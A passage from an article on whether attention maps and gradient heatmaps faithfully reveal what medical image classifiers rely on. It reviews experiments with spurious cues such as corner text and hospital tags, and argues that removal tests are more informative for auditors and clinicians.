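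They then switched off the same head in a classifier trained on chest X-rays. The diagnosis changed in 6 of the 123 images where the corner had attracted attention and in 4 of the other 77, or about 5% in both groups. Switching off three heads changed more diagnoses, but again no more often in the first group.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network uses the text through many redundant heads, which would make the text a hidden shortcut. A simpler explanation fits the results at least as well. The head may respond to high-contrast text that the classifier does not use for its diagnosis. The head already attended to the corner before the network had learned anything about chest diseases, so that attention can't have begun as a learned link between the text and a disease.

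Their image edits could have helped decide between the explanations if they had measured the effect on the diagnosis and not just on attention. If removing the text changed the diagnosis more often than removing an equally large empty area, that would be real evidence that the model relies on the text.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used models that they knew did or did not rely on a spurious cue. In one experiment, they added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children before puberty and trained a network to estimate age groups. They then added the tag to X-rays from other groups. They classed the network as relying on the tag if its prediction switched to the pre-puberty group more than 85% of the time, and as ignoring the tag if it switched less than 10% of the time.

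Adebayo and colleagues scored each heatmap's similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. For hand X-rays, four gradient-based methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 on networks that relied on the tag, but still scored 0.46 to 0.61 on networks that ignored it. For dog photographs, the plain gradient scored higher on the network that ignored the tag (0.76) than on the one that used it (0.71). Dark areas shared by the maps may raise all these scores, but a reader could easily conclude that the wrong network relied on the tag.

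The same experiment shows how an auditor can wrongly clear a model. If the auditor looks only at X-rays without the tag, no heatmap can highlight it, even though the network would use the tag if it were there. The experiment used older convolutional networks and maps that were not based on attention, so its figures may not apply to vision transformers. But the test of adding the suspected cue and checking whether the prediction changes works for any classifier.

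### Should auditors and clinicians see the maps?

Attention maps can help decide what to test. An auditor checking thousands of images could look for repeated bright spots outside the diseased area, then remove the suspected cue from some images and add it to others. Chung and colleagues recommend attention maps for finding the most important location and Transformer Attribution for other purposes. Their evidence is only about localisation, and the results vary a lot. The brightest point of the label-trained network's attention map fell inside the experts' box in 94% of bone X-rays but only 30% of breast MRI images.

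An auditor who follows up only the bright spots will miss any cue that attention doesn't reveal. The audit should therefore include removal tests on a random sample of images with ordinary-looking maps. Computing time is not always a good reason to skip these tests. Discarding each token once for 1,000 images takes 197,000 runs, or a little over three minutes at 1,000 runs a second. Token Insight and large three-dimensional scans take much longer, so a quick first selection is more useful in those cases.

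Attention maps can make a prediction look better supported than it is, which is the case against showing them at all. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) call such heatmaps "reassuring but not faithful", based on tests of models that answer written questions about chest X-rays. LLaVA-RAD gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, yet its attention could still be plotted over the X-ray. For three versions of another model, MedGemma, the correlation between attention and the effect of covering patches was between −0.17 and −0.05 on one data set and about 0.06 on another.

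These models generate text instead of classifying from a class token, so the correlations don't carry over directly. The plotting problem still applies because a heatmap usually shows relative brightness, so some patches stand out even when the whole image has little effect on the answer.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without explanations, people who had not been warned about spurious cues gave the defective classifiers a median rating of 4. With SmoothGrad heatmaps, the median was 3, compared with 4 for sound classifiers. The maps seem to have helped a little, but a rating of 3 is not a rejection. Warning people about possible cues did not lower the rating further.

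The case for withholding the maps is stronger for clinicians than for auditors. An auditor can cover a bright region and rerun the model, while a clinician with a patient waiting usually has to accept or ignore the map. If a hospital wants to show clinicians something, the effect of hiding the marked region would be more informative, for example that the probability of "malignant" falls from 0.90 to 0.30. As in any removal test, the fill value and redundant patches could affect that result.
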